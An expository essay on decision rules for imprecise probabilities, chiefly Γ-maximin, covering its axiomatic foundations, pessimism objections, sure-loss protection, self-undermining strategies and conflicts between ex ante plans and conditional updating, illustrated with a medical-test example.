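In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed how much of independence a cautious agent can keep. Their agent chooses between options that may include lotteries with known odds. The axioms are:

- The agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of options, and is not indifferent between all of them.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.
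- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The agent's preferences determine the set uniquely.

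The doctor's options illustrate the last two axioms. If treating and the mild treatment are each mixed half and half with a sure 6, their lower expectations become 4 and 4.5, so the mild treatment still ranks higher. A sure outcome is equally good in every state, so it cannot act as a hedge. Treating and waiting are equally good under Γ-maximin, each with a lower expectation of 2, but mixing them, with probability 1/3 of treating, guarantees 4.

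To see why the axioms lead to a minimum, let V(a) be the sure utility that the agent considers as good as option a. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to every outcome of a raises V(a) by that constant, and that doubling every outcome doubles V(a). Given any two options, we can add a constant to one so that they are equally good, apply uncertainty aversion, and then subtract half the constant from the value of the even mixture. The mixture of the original options is therefore worth at least the average of their values, so V is concave. A concave function that also scales and shifts in this way is the minimum of a collection of linear functions. The second axiom ensures that each linear function is an expectation under some probability distribution.

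The theorem describes cautious agents precisely, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must be cautious. Someone who maximises expected utility also satisfies every axiom, using a set with one member. The axioms also don't require the set to match the evidence, so a doctor who knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8 can satisfy them while acting on a range of 0.35 to 0.65.

Uncertainty aversion is also hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. It is the assumption that hedging between equally good options is never worse than choosing either one, an attitude some people have and others lack. If we assume instead that hedging is never better, the same proof leads to Γ-maximax.

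Even certainty independence excludes some reasonable agents, because it implies that the size of the stakes makes no difference to the choice. Under the smooth rule with k = 1, the doctor values waiting at 3.43 and the mild treatment at 3, and so prefers to wait. If we double every utility, waiting is worth 5.6 and the mild treatment 6, so the doctor switches to the mild treatment. It does not seem irrational to become more cautious as the stakes rise.

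### Using caution to complete an incomplete ranking

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) derive Γ-maximin in a different way, starting from preferences that the agent can defend to anyone. They call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong.

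In their model, one option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the credal set. This leaves many pairs unranked. The doctor cannot prove that treating is better than the mild treatment, or that it is worse. Since the doctor has to choose anyway, the agent also needs a complete ranking, and two conditions link it to the first:

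- Consistency: if one option is objectively at least as good as another, the agent ranks it at least as high.
- Caution: if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a sure one, the agent ranks the sure one at least as high.

These conditions imply Γ-maximin. Treating has an expected utility between 2 and 8. It is objectively at least as good as any sure utility up to 2, so by consistency it is worth at least 2. It is not objectively at least as good as a sure utility above 2, such as 2.1, so by caution it is worth no more than 2. The same reasoning shows that every option is worth its lower expectation.

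The argument suits decisions that someone must justify to others. A doctor who chooses a guaranteed 2.1 over treating can point to a distribution under which treating would have been worse, but a doctor who treats can point to one under which treating is better, and the sceptic can refute neither. Both choices are subjectively rational in the paper's informal sense, so preferring the cautious one requires an extra assumption.

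This result depends heavily on that assumption. If the agent instead takes the uncertain option unless the sure one is objectively at least as good, treating is worth 8 and the agent follows Γ-maximax. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq use axioms that compare both the best and the worst cases, and so complete the same ranking with the Hurwicz rule. In *From Preferences to Choice*, Girlanda (2014) studies an agent who considers several ways of completing the ranking at once, and whose attitude towards them determines the result.

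A departure from a safe default may need a justification, but this defends caution only when the option with a sure utility is the default. Before the test, waiting was the best option, and the mild treatment would have been the departure.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Savage called Wald's maximin rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, and complained that an agent who follows it may act as though ignorant no matter how much evidence comes in. For example, a doctor who knew nothing about the prior probability of disease would give the mild treatment whatever the test showed, because the probability of disease would still range from 0 to 1 after any result.

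John Harsanyi made a similar objection in 1975, in a critique of John Rawls's use of maximin in ethics. In his example, you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a good job in Chicago. To take the good job you have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you should stay in New York, because the worst outcome of flying is death.

Under Γ-maximin, you would not turn down a good job for a dull one in New York just because the good job requires a flight, if you know that a crash is very unlikely. Suppose the good job has utility 10, the dull job 3, and death −10,000. If you know that the chance of a crash is at most one in a million, the lower expectation of flying is about 9.99, so you would fly. You would stay in New York only if you could not rule out a chance above about 1 in 1,430.

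The charge of pessimism is decisive against a rule that considers every distribution possible. It is weaker against one that starts from a narrow range, but it still applies, because Γ-maximin gives full weight to any distribution in the credal set, however doubtful. By choosing the mild treatment, the doctor also gives up at least 1 unit of expected utility at every probability in the range, and 5 if p is 0.8.

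Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, reply that the minimax rule is less pessimistic than people often think. Its solution often coincides with the Bayesian solution under a maximum-entropy distribution, which few people consider pessimistic. In the doctor's case, this defence requires randomising, because no single distribution would lead a Bayesian to choose the mild treatment.

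Γ-maximax is open to the opposite objection. If the chance of a crash were anywhere between one in a million and one half, you would still fly under Γ-maximax. Under the Hurwicz rule, you would stay in New York for any α above about 0.0014, because a one-half chance of losing 10,000 outweighs everything else. When the stakes are very unequal, even a small weight on the worst case can determine the decision.

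### When the limits decide everything

A related objection is that the ends of a range determine the choice, even though they are often the least reliable part of the range. Suppose the lowest possible false-positive rate is 0.05, and a "yes" has come in.

| Highest possible false-positive rate | Lowest probability of H | Lower expectation of treating | Γ-maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.303 | 3.03 | Treat |
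| 0.47 | 0.299 | 2.99 | Mild treatment |

A change of 0.01 in one limit reverses the decision. If the true rate were 0.05, this reversal would lower the patient's expected utility from 8 to 3.

Every rule that produces a choice, including averaging over false-positive rates, has some threshold like this. But Γ-maximin depends only on the limits, while the average depends on the whole distribution and barely changes when the upper limit moves from 0.46 to 0.47.

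Rare disasters make the problem worse. Suppose the false-positive rate is at most 0.4, so treating is worth at least 3.33, but the treatment might also cause a fatal reaction with utility −1,000. A trial of 10,000 patients found no fatal reactions. The usual 95% upper limit on the rate of such reactions is about 3 in 10,000, and the 99% limit is about 4.6 in 10,000. The lower expectation of treating is 3.03 with the 95% limit and 2.87 with the 99% limit. With the same data, the doctor therefore treats if the 95% limit is used but gives the mild treatment if the 99% limit is used.

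Γ-maximax is just as sensitive, but to the favourable limits. If the highest possible false-positive rate is 0.8 and the lowest is 0.19, the doctor treats, because treating is worth at most 5.13 and waiting at most 5. If the lowest is 0.21 instead, treating is worth at most 4.88, so the doctor waits. The Hurwicz rule depends on both limits, so an error in either can change its choice.

Critics often propose soft boundaries instead of hard ones, so that distributions belong to the set to varying degrees, as in Good's bell curve over weights of evidence. Grünwald and Halpern point out that such degrees amount to a single distribution over distributions, which brings the agent back to ordinary Bayesian decision theory. They also argue that some hard boundaries are natural.

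Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. You pick one, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it. You may then stay with your door or switch to the remaining one. The rules make the probability that the host reveals the prize exactly 0, so this limit does not come from anyone's judgement.

You don't know which door the host would open if you had picked the prize. This is the three-prisoners puzzle again, with the host as the guard and your door as prisoner A, so staying wins with a probability between 0 and 1/2. The Γ-maximin choice is therefore to switch. The usual calculation gives the same answer, but only by assuming that the host would choose between the two doors at random.

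Ellsberg's urn has real limits too, since it cannot contain fewer than 0 or more than 60 black balls. The reply works well for limits like these, which come from physical facts or the rules of a procedure. It does not help a doctor whose limits come from a confidence interval or an expert's guess. Such a doctor should at least check whether other defensible limits would change the decision.

### Milnor's axioms

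No rule for complete ignorance satisfies every reasonable condition, so violating independence is a less serious objection than it would be if one did. Milnor (1951) studied the main rules axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*, which appeared in print in 1954. Hurwicz had characterised his own rule earlier, using axioms he credited to Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*.

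The table puts Milnor's ten axioms into plain words. The first rule, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every state the same probability. The Hurwicz column also covers maximax.

| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz (α below 1) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule ranks all the options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming options or states changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
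| An option that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny changes in utility do not reverse a strict ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the unit or zero point of utility changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an option does not change how the others rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding an option that is nowhere better than all the others does not change how they rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
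| Adding the same amount to every option in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An even mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Hurwicz rule fails the last axiom even when α is high. Suppose α is 3/4 and there are three states. An option that pays 0, 10 and 0 in those states and an option that pays 0, 0 and 10 both have a Hurwicz value of 2.5. Their even mixture pays 0, 5 and 5, so its Hurwicz value is only 1.25.

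To see why the axioms conflict, suppose the doctor knows nothing about whether the patient is sick. Treating is worth 10 if the patient is sick and 0 if not, and waiting is worth 1 if the patient is sick and 6 if not. Subtract 1 from each option's value if the patient is sick, so that treating is worth 9 or 0 and waiting is worth 0 or 6. Then add a third option, worth 7.5 if the patient is sick and −1.5 if not, which is worse than treating in both cases.

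Adding 1.5 to the value of every option in the state where the patient is healthy then makes the third option worth 7.5 and 0, and waiting worth 0 and 7.5. Swapping the names of the two states turns one option into the other, so they must be equally good. Treating is better than the third option, so it is also better than waiting. These axioms always lead to Laplace's rule, which compares the totals, here 10 for treating and 7 for waiting.

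But we could also divide the healthy patients into those who have a cold and those who do not. Treating is then worth 10, 0 and 0, and waiting is worth 1, 6 and 6. The totals are 10 and 13, so the same argument now favours waiting. The colds have nothing to do with the decision, and an agent who wants to ignore them has to give up one of the other axioms.

Maximin and the Hurwicz rule give up the axiom that adding the same amount to every option in one state should not change the choice. This is why an unavoidable extra loss for sick patients changed the doctor's choice under Γ-maximin. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom, but its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Dependence on unavoidable losses seems easier to defend than dependence on the menu, because someone who is already badly off in one state may have good reason to seek protection there.

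A doctor who has a range of probabilities is not completely ignorant, so would reject the axiom about renaming states. Milnor's table therefore doesn't show which rule for credal sets is best, but it weakens any argument for rejecting Γ-maximin because it violates just one attractive condition.

### Bets that add up to a loss

Γ-maximin is one of the rules that Schervish and colleagues proved safe from sure loss, as long as the agent accepts only bets that it prefers to not betting. For Γ-maximin, the result follows from a simple inequality:

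lower expectation of (X + Y) ≥ lower expectation of X + lower expectation of Y

A Γ-maximin agent prefers a bet to doing nothing only if the bet's lower expectation is above zero. Under the distribution that is worst for the sum of two such bets, X and Y, each bet's expectation is at least its own lower expectation, so the sum's lower expectation is also above zero. The same is true of any package of such bets, so no package can lose money in every state.

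Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the patient has the disease and another pays 1 if not. If the probability of disease could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, a Γ-maximin agent will pay up to 0.2 for each ticket. Together, the tickets cost at most 0.4 and always pay 1.

Γ-maximax does not provide this protection. An agent who uses it values each ticket at 0.8 and, considering the offers separately, would pay up to 1.6 for a certain payment of 1. Under the Hurwicz rule, each ticket is worth 0.8 − 0.6α, so the agent could pay more than 1 for the pair if α is below 1/2.

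Raising α does not always prevent a sure loss. Suppose there are n states, the agent knows nothing about their probabilities, and someone sells a separate ticket on each state that pays 1 if that state occurs. The Hurwicz value of each ticket is 1 − α, so if α is below 1 − 1/n, the agent can pay more for the full set than the guaranteed payment of 1. With ten states and an α of 0.85, the agent can pay nearly 1.5. Only an α of 1, which is Γ-maximin, protects the agent however many states there are, and this is an advantage over more moderate rules.

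An agent that uses Γ-maximin to choose one bet from each of several pairs can end up with a set of bets that pays less in every state than another set it could have chosen, although neither set loses money.

### Would Γ-maximin recommend itself?

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, turn this into a more general argument. You can use a decision theory to choose an option in a given problem, but also to choose a strategy when you don't know what problem you will face. They show that Γ-maximin, used to choose a strategy, can rule out following Γ-maximin.

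Their example modifies Ellsberg's bets by adding £1 to each of the ambiguous ones. Utility is measured in pounds.

| Problem | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First | Black, plus £1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 to 7.67 |
| Second | Red or yellow, plus £1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 to 11 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

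Γ-maximin selects "red" in the first problem and "black or yellow" in the second. Suppose a fair coin will decide which problem you face, and you have to leave instructions for both. Whatever the colour of the ball, instructions that match these choices are worth an average of 5, and the opposite instructions are worth an average of 6. Γ-maximin therefore recommends the opposite instructions, even though it recommends against following them in either problem on its own.

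The Oxford lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view* calls a theory strongly self-undermining if it rejects every strategy that follows its own recommendations. Γ-maximin is strongly self-undermining in this example because it rejects the only strategy that follows it. E-admissibility and maximality are never strongly self-undermining.

Pettigrew and colleagues give two reasons why this is a defect. First, if Γ-maximin were the correct theory of rational choice, following it would be irrational, which seems absurd. Second, the theory would give conflicting advice to someone who had reached one of the problems and remembered the instructions. They compare this to David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine and calls itself unacceptable.

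This argument is close to Raiffa's, except that the extra pound turns indifference into a strict preference. The coin combines two ambiguous bets that hedge each other, and the hedge disappears once you know which problem you face. The new feature is that you face only one decision, so a defender cannot reply, as Levi did to Elga, that an agent has no duty to coordinate separate decisions.

A defender of Γ-maximin could reply that the rule applies only to ordinary options and not to strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that a choice between strategies has the same form as an ordinary choice between bets, so the defender would have to explain why the rule applies to one and not the other. The defender could instead change how the agent updates on learning which problem it faces, but they think this would be a serious drawback, because the coin provides no evidence about the urn.

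A third reply is that the example was specially constructed. With these payoffs, Γ-maximin recommends against its own strategy only if the chance of facing the first problem is between 0.35 and 0.65. However, *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), an earlier draft on PhilArchive, finds the same conflict when the agent may face any problem with two options and two states, with all utilities from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the probability of one state lies between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, maximising expected utility at the midpoint of that range has a higher worst-case expected utility than following Γ-maximin.

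The 2025 paper adds a general theorem. Suppose the agent has precise probabilities for the problems it may face, spread widely enough that ties in expected utility almost never occur. Suppose also that no single distribution in the credal set would lead to the same choices as Γ-maximin. Then Γ-maximin rules out the strategy of following Γ-maximin and breaking ties at random. This is because averaging over many problems works like randomising, so for every strategy that no single distribution supports, some expected-utility strategy does better on average in every state of the world.

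The theorem requires precise probabilities for the problems. An agent who cannot put a number on a false-positive rate may be equally unable to say how likely it is to face each decision. If the agent in the urn example knows nothing about how likely each problem is, following Γ-maximin has a lower expectation of 3.33, and no other strategy has a higher one. The opposite instructions have a lower expectation of 1. The conflict returns if the agent can place the chance of the first problem between, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

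Γ-maximax also gives conflicting recommendations when a fair coin selects the problem. In each problem it recommends the bet with the extra pound, and these two bets together are worth exactly 6. Before the toss, however, it recommends a plan to bet on "red" in the first problem and on "red or yellow, plus £1" in the second, because this plan could be worth up to 7.17. The Hurwicz rule has one of these two conflicts if α is above 0.65 or below 0.35. Between those values, its recommendations before and after the toss agree in this example, but the interval shrinks towards 1/2 as the extra payment gets smaller.

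Pettigrew shows that maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule all recommend themselves under total ignorance about the states and the problems. Any strategy might face a problem in which every option is worth 0, or one in which every option is worth the maximum, so all strategies have the same worst and best cases. A rule based only on those cases ranks all strategies equally and so ranks none above its own. The fact that these rules recommend themselves therefore counts little in their favour.

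## Fixing a plan before the evidence or choosing after it

An agent using Γ-maximin can choose instructions before a coin toss and reject them afterwards, even though the toss reveals nothing about the urn. The same can happen when the agent learns something relevant, such as a test result. Under what statisticians call an ex ante rule, the doctor ranks whole plans before the medical test, and each plan covers both a "yes" and a "no". Under a conditional rule, the doctor sees the result first and then ranks the options. An agent with a single probability distribution makes the same decisions either way, but an agent with a range of distributions may not.

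### How the doctor's choice changes

Any plan that departs from waiting after a "no" is worth less than 5 at every false-positive rate. That leaves three plans worth considering:

| Plan | If f = 0.05 | If f = 0.8 | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait whatever the result | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mild treatment after "yes", wait after "no" | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Treat after "yes", wait after "no" | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

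If f is 0.8, for example, 80% of patients test "yes". Under the second plan they get the mild treatment, worth 3, while the other 20% wait, with an expected utility of 5. The average is 3.4.

Before the test, Γ-maximin therefore recommends waiting, whatever the result. No plan can guarantee more than 5, because the test may be worthless. But after a "yes" the doctor switches to the mild treatment, since waiting could now be worth as little as 2. A doctor who chooses after the result therefore follows the second plan, which guarantees only 3.4.

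The doctor switches after a "yes" because what would have followed a "no" no longer counts. If f is 0.05, waiting is worth 2 after a "yes", which 20% of patients get, and 5.75 after a "no". Before the result is known, waiting is therefore worth an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5.75 = 5.

Randomising reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. A doctor who treats with probability 1/3 after a "yes", and otherwise waits, has a guarantee of 4.2.

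The conflict can also arise with a clearly informative test. If f is between 0.05 and 0.4, a "yes" always raises the probability of disease. Before the test, Γ-maximin still recommends waiting whatever the result, which guarantees 5. After a "yes", the doctor treats, and that plan guarantees only about 4.5. The upper limit on f must be below 0.3 for the two approaches to agree on treating.

The Hurwicz rule has the same problem. The plan to treat after a "yes" has a lower expectation of 2.6 and an upper expectation of 6.2, so its value is 6.2 − 3.6α. This exceeds 5 only if α is below 1/3, but after a "yes" the doctor treats whenever α is below 5/6.

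| Weight on the worst case | Plan for a "yes" | Choice after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1/3 | Treat | Treat |
| α between 1/3 and 5/6 | Wait | Treat |
| α above 5/6 | Wait | Mild treatment |

Under minimax regret, the doctor plans to wait but treats after seeing the test result. Under the smooth rule, with f equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.8 before the test, the doctor also plans to wait, but gives the mild treatment after the result if k is above 1.57. Averaging over f with a fixed distribution never causes such a switch, because it amounts to using a single model.

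### Paying to avoid a free test

A doctor who expects to apply Γ-maximin after the result has reason to avoid the test. Without the test, the doctor would wait and be guaranteed 5, but testing first lowers the guarantee to 3.4. The doctor would therefore give up as much as 1.6 of guaranteed value to avoid a free result.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this cannot happen to an agent who maximises expected utility under a single distribution. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains why. An agent who ignores the evidence has to choose one option for all results, and so gets the highest of the options' averages, whereas one who looks can choose the best option for each result, and so gets the average of the highest values, which is at least as large. For example, if the doctor knew that f was 0.05, the test would raise expected utility from 5 to 6.2.

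Bradley and Steele use a pair of urns to show how the theorem fails for ranges. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin is tossed to choose an urn, and a marble is drawn from it. You may bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. The chance of black is 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of exactly 1.

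Now suppose you can first find out which urn the coin selected. Whichever it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A Γ-maximin agent will decline the bet and get 0. Before finding out, the agent would pay up to 1 not to know.

Optimists can have the opposite problem. Suppose a Γ-maximax agent can take a sure 2 instead of betting. Without knowing which urn it faces, the agent takes the 2, because the bet is worth only 1. If it learns the urn, it bets, because the bet could then be worth 3. This happens with either urn, so before learning, the agent sees that the information would leave it with a bet worth 1 instead of a sure 2, and it would pay up to 1 to stay ignorant.

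Someone with a credal set can prefer ignorance even though Good's theorem applies to each member of the set. Bradley and Steele explain this by imagining the set as a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in urn Y. Each would like to see which urn it is, and then bet only if it is the one they think holds the black marbles. But the committee will make that decision, and if it uses Γ-maximin, it will decline the bet whichever urn it is. Both members therefore prefer to bet without looking.

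Under maximality, the committee may bet or decline after looking, so its members cannot predict what it will do. For Mrs Black, the value of looking could be anywhere from −0.5, if the committee bets only when the urn is Y, to 1.5, if it bets only when the urn is X. Paying a small price not to look is worth slightly less than 1, which is inside that range. Bradley and Steele rank one option above another only if its whole range is higher under every distribution, so here the agent may look or pay not to look.

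They prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. For any probability distribution in Γ, maximality allows the later choices with the highest expected utility under that distribution. By Good's theorem, looking at the evidence and then making those choices does not lower expected utility under that distribution. They therefore prefer maximality to Γ-maximin, and note that no rule can do better on this point.

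This advantage is modest. In the medical test, maximality permits the doctor to give up as much as 2.4 to avoid the result, because the doctor might treat after a "yes", and that plan is worth only 2.6 if f is 0.8. That leaves the doctor hardly better protected than one who will give up as much as 1.6.

### Seidenfeld's sequential problem

In the urn example, the information changes the range of probabilities for the event you are betting on. A problem devised by Teddy Seidenfeld shows that an agent may also pay to avoid information that is irrelevant to an uncertain event. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, set out a version of it. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone will toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with E. You choose one of these:

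| Choice | Price | Lower expectation after the price |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E does not | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| See the toss, then choose between a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if E happens, and a bet that pays 1 if it does not | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The second choice is worth 0.5 before the price, whatever the probability of E, because the coin gives you the same chance of winning whether or not E occurs. You could get the same bet for less through the third choice, by betting on E after heads and against E after tails. That plan would be worth 0.15 after the price.

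But a Γ-maximin agent will not follow it. Once the coin has landed, the agent faces the three options from Seidenfeld's earlier example and takes the sure 0.4. The agent expects this, so it pays an extra 0.05 to commit to the bet before the toss.

Either of two changes removes this result. If the agent can toss another fair coin afterwards to choose between betting on E and against it, the third choice is worth 0.15. Kikuti and colleagues instead make the original coin imprecise, with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.5. The bet in the second choice then has a lower expectation of 0.45, or 0.05 after the price, so the agent is indifferent between it and seeing the toss.

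### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement between plans and later choices by imagining a bookie who picks a distribution from the credal set to harm the agent. The agent should follow the ex ante plan if the bookie has to pick before the evidence arrives, and the conditional rule if the bookie can see the evidence first.

We can put their main example in terms of a coin and a light. The coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and the agent loses 1 for a wrong guess. Before guessing, the agent sees a red or green light, but knows nothing about how its colour is related to the toss. An agent who ignores the light and guesses heads has an expected loss of 1/3. An agent who updates on the colour has a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of heads, and Γ-minimax then recommends guessing at random, with an expected loss of 1/2. The agent knows both expected losses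 before the light comes on.

If the bookie moves early, the loss of 1/3 is correct. If the bookie moves late, the colour of the light helps the bookie more than the agent, because the bookie can make heads unlikely after either colour. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, as long as the agent is clear about which game they are playing.

As with randomising, the early game describes the medical test better, because the laboratory's false-positive rate is already fixed. A bookie who could move late would pick a rate of 0.05 for a doctor who waits after a "yes" and 0.8 for a doctor who waits after a "no", but no single laboratory has both rates. Grünwald and Halpern admit that agents rarely face an actual bookie, so the games don't prove that either rule is rational, but they show what each protects against.

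They also show that the best plan can ignore the evidence if, for every prior probability of the hypothesis that the set allows, some distribution in the set with that prior makes the evidence and the hypothesis independent. The doctor's set meets this condition because it includes a rate of 0.8, which makes the test worthless.

The best plan can differ from both updating on the evidence and ignoring it. Suppose the contestant in the Monty Hall problem loses slightly more by wrongly switching doors than by wrongly staying. The best plan is still to switch every time, which wins with probability 2/3. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened would stay, to avoid the extra loss. A contestant who updates and then minimises the worst expected loss would switch only about half the time, and so win about half the time.

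Grünwald and Halpern then judge updating by a different standard: whether the agent's reported probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster meets this standard if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. They extend the idea to ranges and add that an agent should not report wider ranges than necessary. By this standard, the doctor should ignore the test and keep reporting 0.2, because 0.2 lies inside the ranges after both results. If f is at most 0.4, updating also meets the standard, because the range after a "yes" no longer contains 0.2. Always reporting 0.2 still meets it, so the doctor may update on this more informative test but does not have to.

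### Rectangular sets and what they cost

An agent can avoid these conflicts by starting with a rectangular credal set. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider named this condition and gave a general form of it in 2003. We can build a distribution by taking the probabilities of the possible results from one distribution in the set and the posterior for each result from any distribution in the set, not necessarily the same one each time. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution built this way.

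If the set is rectangular, Grünwald and Halpern show that choosing by the conditional rule after each result also gives a best plan beforehand. If every distribution also gives every result a positive probability, the reverse holds too. The bookie gains nothing by choosing a distribution after seeing the result, because a rectangular set already contains every combination the bookie could produce that way.

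The doctor's set is not rectangular. Suppose we take the 0.8 probability of a "yes" and the 0.2 posterior after a "no" from the model with f = 0.8, and the 0.8 posterior after a "yes" from the model with f = 0.05. This combination gives a prior probability of disease of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but the doctor knows that the prior is 0.2.

| | Doctor's own set | Smallest rectangular set containing it |
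|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of disease | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Lower expectation of waiting whatever the result | 5 | 2.6 |
| Lower expectation of mild treatment after "yes", waiting after "no" | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Lower expectation of treating after "yes", waiting after "no" | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With the larger set, the doctor plans to give the mild treatment after a "yes" and keeps to the plan. But to do so, the doctor has to disregard good records showing that one patient in five has the disease. If the test became unavailable, the doctor would give every patient the mild treatment, because waiting could be worth as little as 2.6.

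Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent will learn things. A set that is rectangular for an agent who will see the data before learning the true state is usually not rectangular for one who will learn the state first. If every result is possible in every state, only a set containing a single prior is rectangular for both orders. An agent would therefore have to fit its beliefs to the order in which it will learn things, which is strange if those beliefs are meant to reflect evidence about the world.

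### When the conditional rule changes the prior

Statisticians often prefer the conditional rule because it is easier to compute and seems more cautious. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, examines whether it really is more cautious. An agent who follows the conditional rule makes the same choices as one who ranks plans using the smallest rectangular set of priors that contains the original set. The conditional rule can therefore bring back priors that the agent had excluded.

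In Lim's example, an official must use a study of one population to decide whether to adopt a policy in another. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect in the target population is within 1 of that, so it is between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The study's result is either good or bad, and is right with probability r, which is at least 1/2.

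Suppose the official also believes that the expected effect in the target population is zero. Then the average effect there is −t when the study population's effect is −2 and t when that effect is 2, for some t between 1 and 3. Adopting the policy regardless of the result is therefore worth exactly 0.

After a bad result, the policy's expected effect is −(2r − 1)t, which is lowest when t is 3. After a good result, the expected effect is (2r − 1)t, which is lowest when t is 1. The two results are equally probable, so the average of the two worst cases is −(2r − 1). If the study is right 90% of the time, an official who averages the worst cases values unconditional adoption at −0.8, although it is worth 0 under every distribution in the original set.

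An official who has to decide before seeing the study's result whether to adopt the policy would now reject it, merely because a study will take place. An official who can wait for the result would adopt the policy after a good one and reject it after a bad one under either rule. In this example, the enlarged set distorts the value of a fixed policy without changing how the official responds to the data.

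The distortion comes from combining t = 3 after one result with t = 1 after the other. Without the belief that the expected effect is zero, the average effects in the two cases can vary separately, and the prior set stays the same. Lim generalises this by grouping states that cannot be distinguished by any data. Ambiguity is partially identified if the agent has a precise probability for each group and the possible distributions within one group do not depend on which distribution is correct within another.

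Lim proves that averaging the sets of posteriors over the possible results gives back the original prior set exactly when the ambiguity has this form. Bayesian updating of a single distribution always has this averaging property, and Lim's result extends it to sets. Lim concludes that statisticians should use the conditional rule only in such cases. The conditional rule may still be more cautious than the ex ante rule, because it allows a different distribution within each group after each result. Lim accepts this extra caution as genuine, since no data could contradict it.

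If the condition holds, it also ensures that a more informative study is never worth less to someone who follows the conditional rule. This helps explain the earlier examples, which both violate the condition. In Bradley and Steele's example, the number of black marbles in one urn determines the number in the other. If you knew nothing about either urn and the contents of one placed no limit on the other, Γ-maximin would recommend declining the bet whether or not you knew which urn it was. In Seidenfeld's problem, E has the same unknown probability after heads as after tails.

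Lim's theorem assumes that all the agent's models give the data the same overall probability. It therefore doesn't apply directly to the medical test, where the probability of a "yes" is 0.2 if f is 0.05 and 0.8 if f is 0.8. But the enlarged set still exists, and it replaces a known prior of 0.2 with a range of 0.08 to 0.68. If the conditional rule is objectionable because it brings back priors the agent had excluded, the same objection applies here.

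The doctor can work out f from the laboratory's results, whereas the data in Lim's cases can't be used to find out how the target population differs from the study population. If 20% of the people the laboratory tests have the disease, the share who test "yes" is 0.16 + 0.8f, so a laboratory that reports 40% positive results must have a false-positive rate of about 0.3. The doctor should ask the laboratory for its share of positive results before choosing between decision rules.

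### When the plan ignores strong evidence

The ex ante rule can also lead to bad decisions. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) study plans that minimise the largest regret, and ask whether a reasonable person would still follow them after seeing the data. In one example, from the economist Jörg Stoye, a trial assigns patients to two treatments by fair coin tosses. On the standard treatment, 550 of 1,000 patients recover, and on the new one, 99 of 100 do.

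The minimax-regret plan scores each treatment by its number of recoveries minus half its number of patients. The standard treatment scores 50 and the new one scores 49, so the plan selects the standard treatment, even though its recovery rate is 55% and the new treatment's is 99%.

Lim and Park look for beliefs that would justify this choice. The plan is the best response to a least favourable distribution, and every such distribution puts all its probability on recovery rates that differ by about 0.023. The difference estimated from the trial is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.02, so nobody who had seen the data would hold the beliefs that justify the plan.

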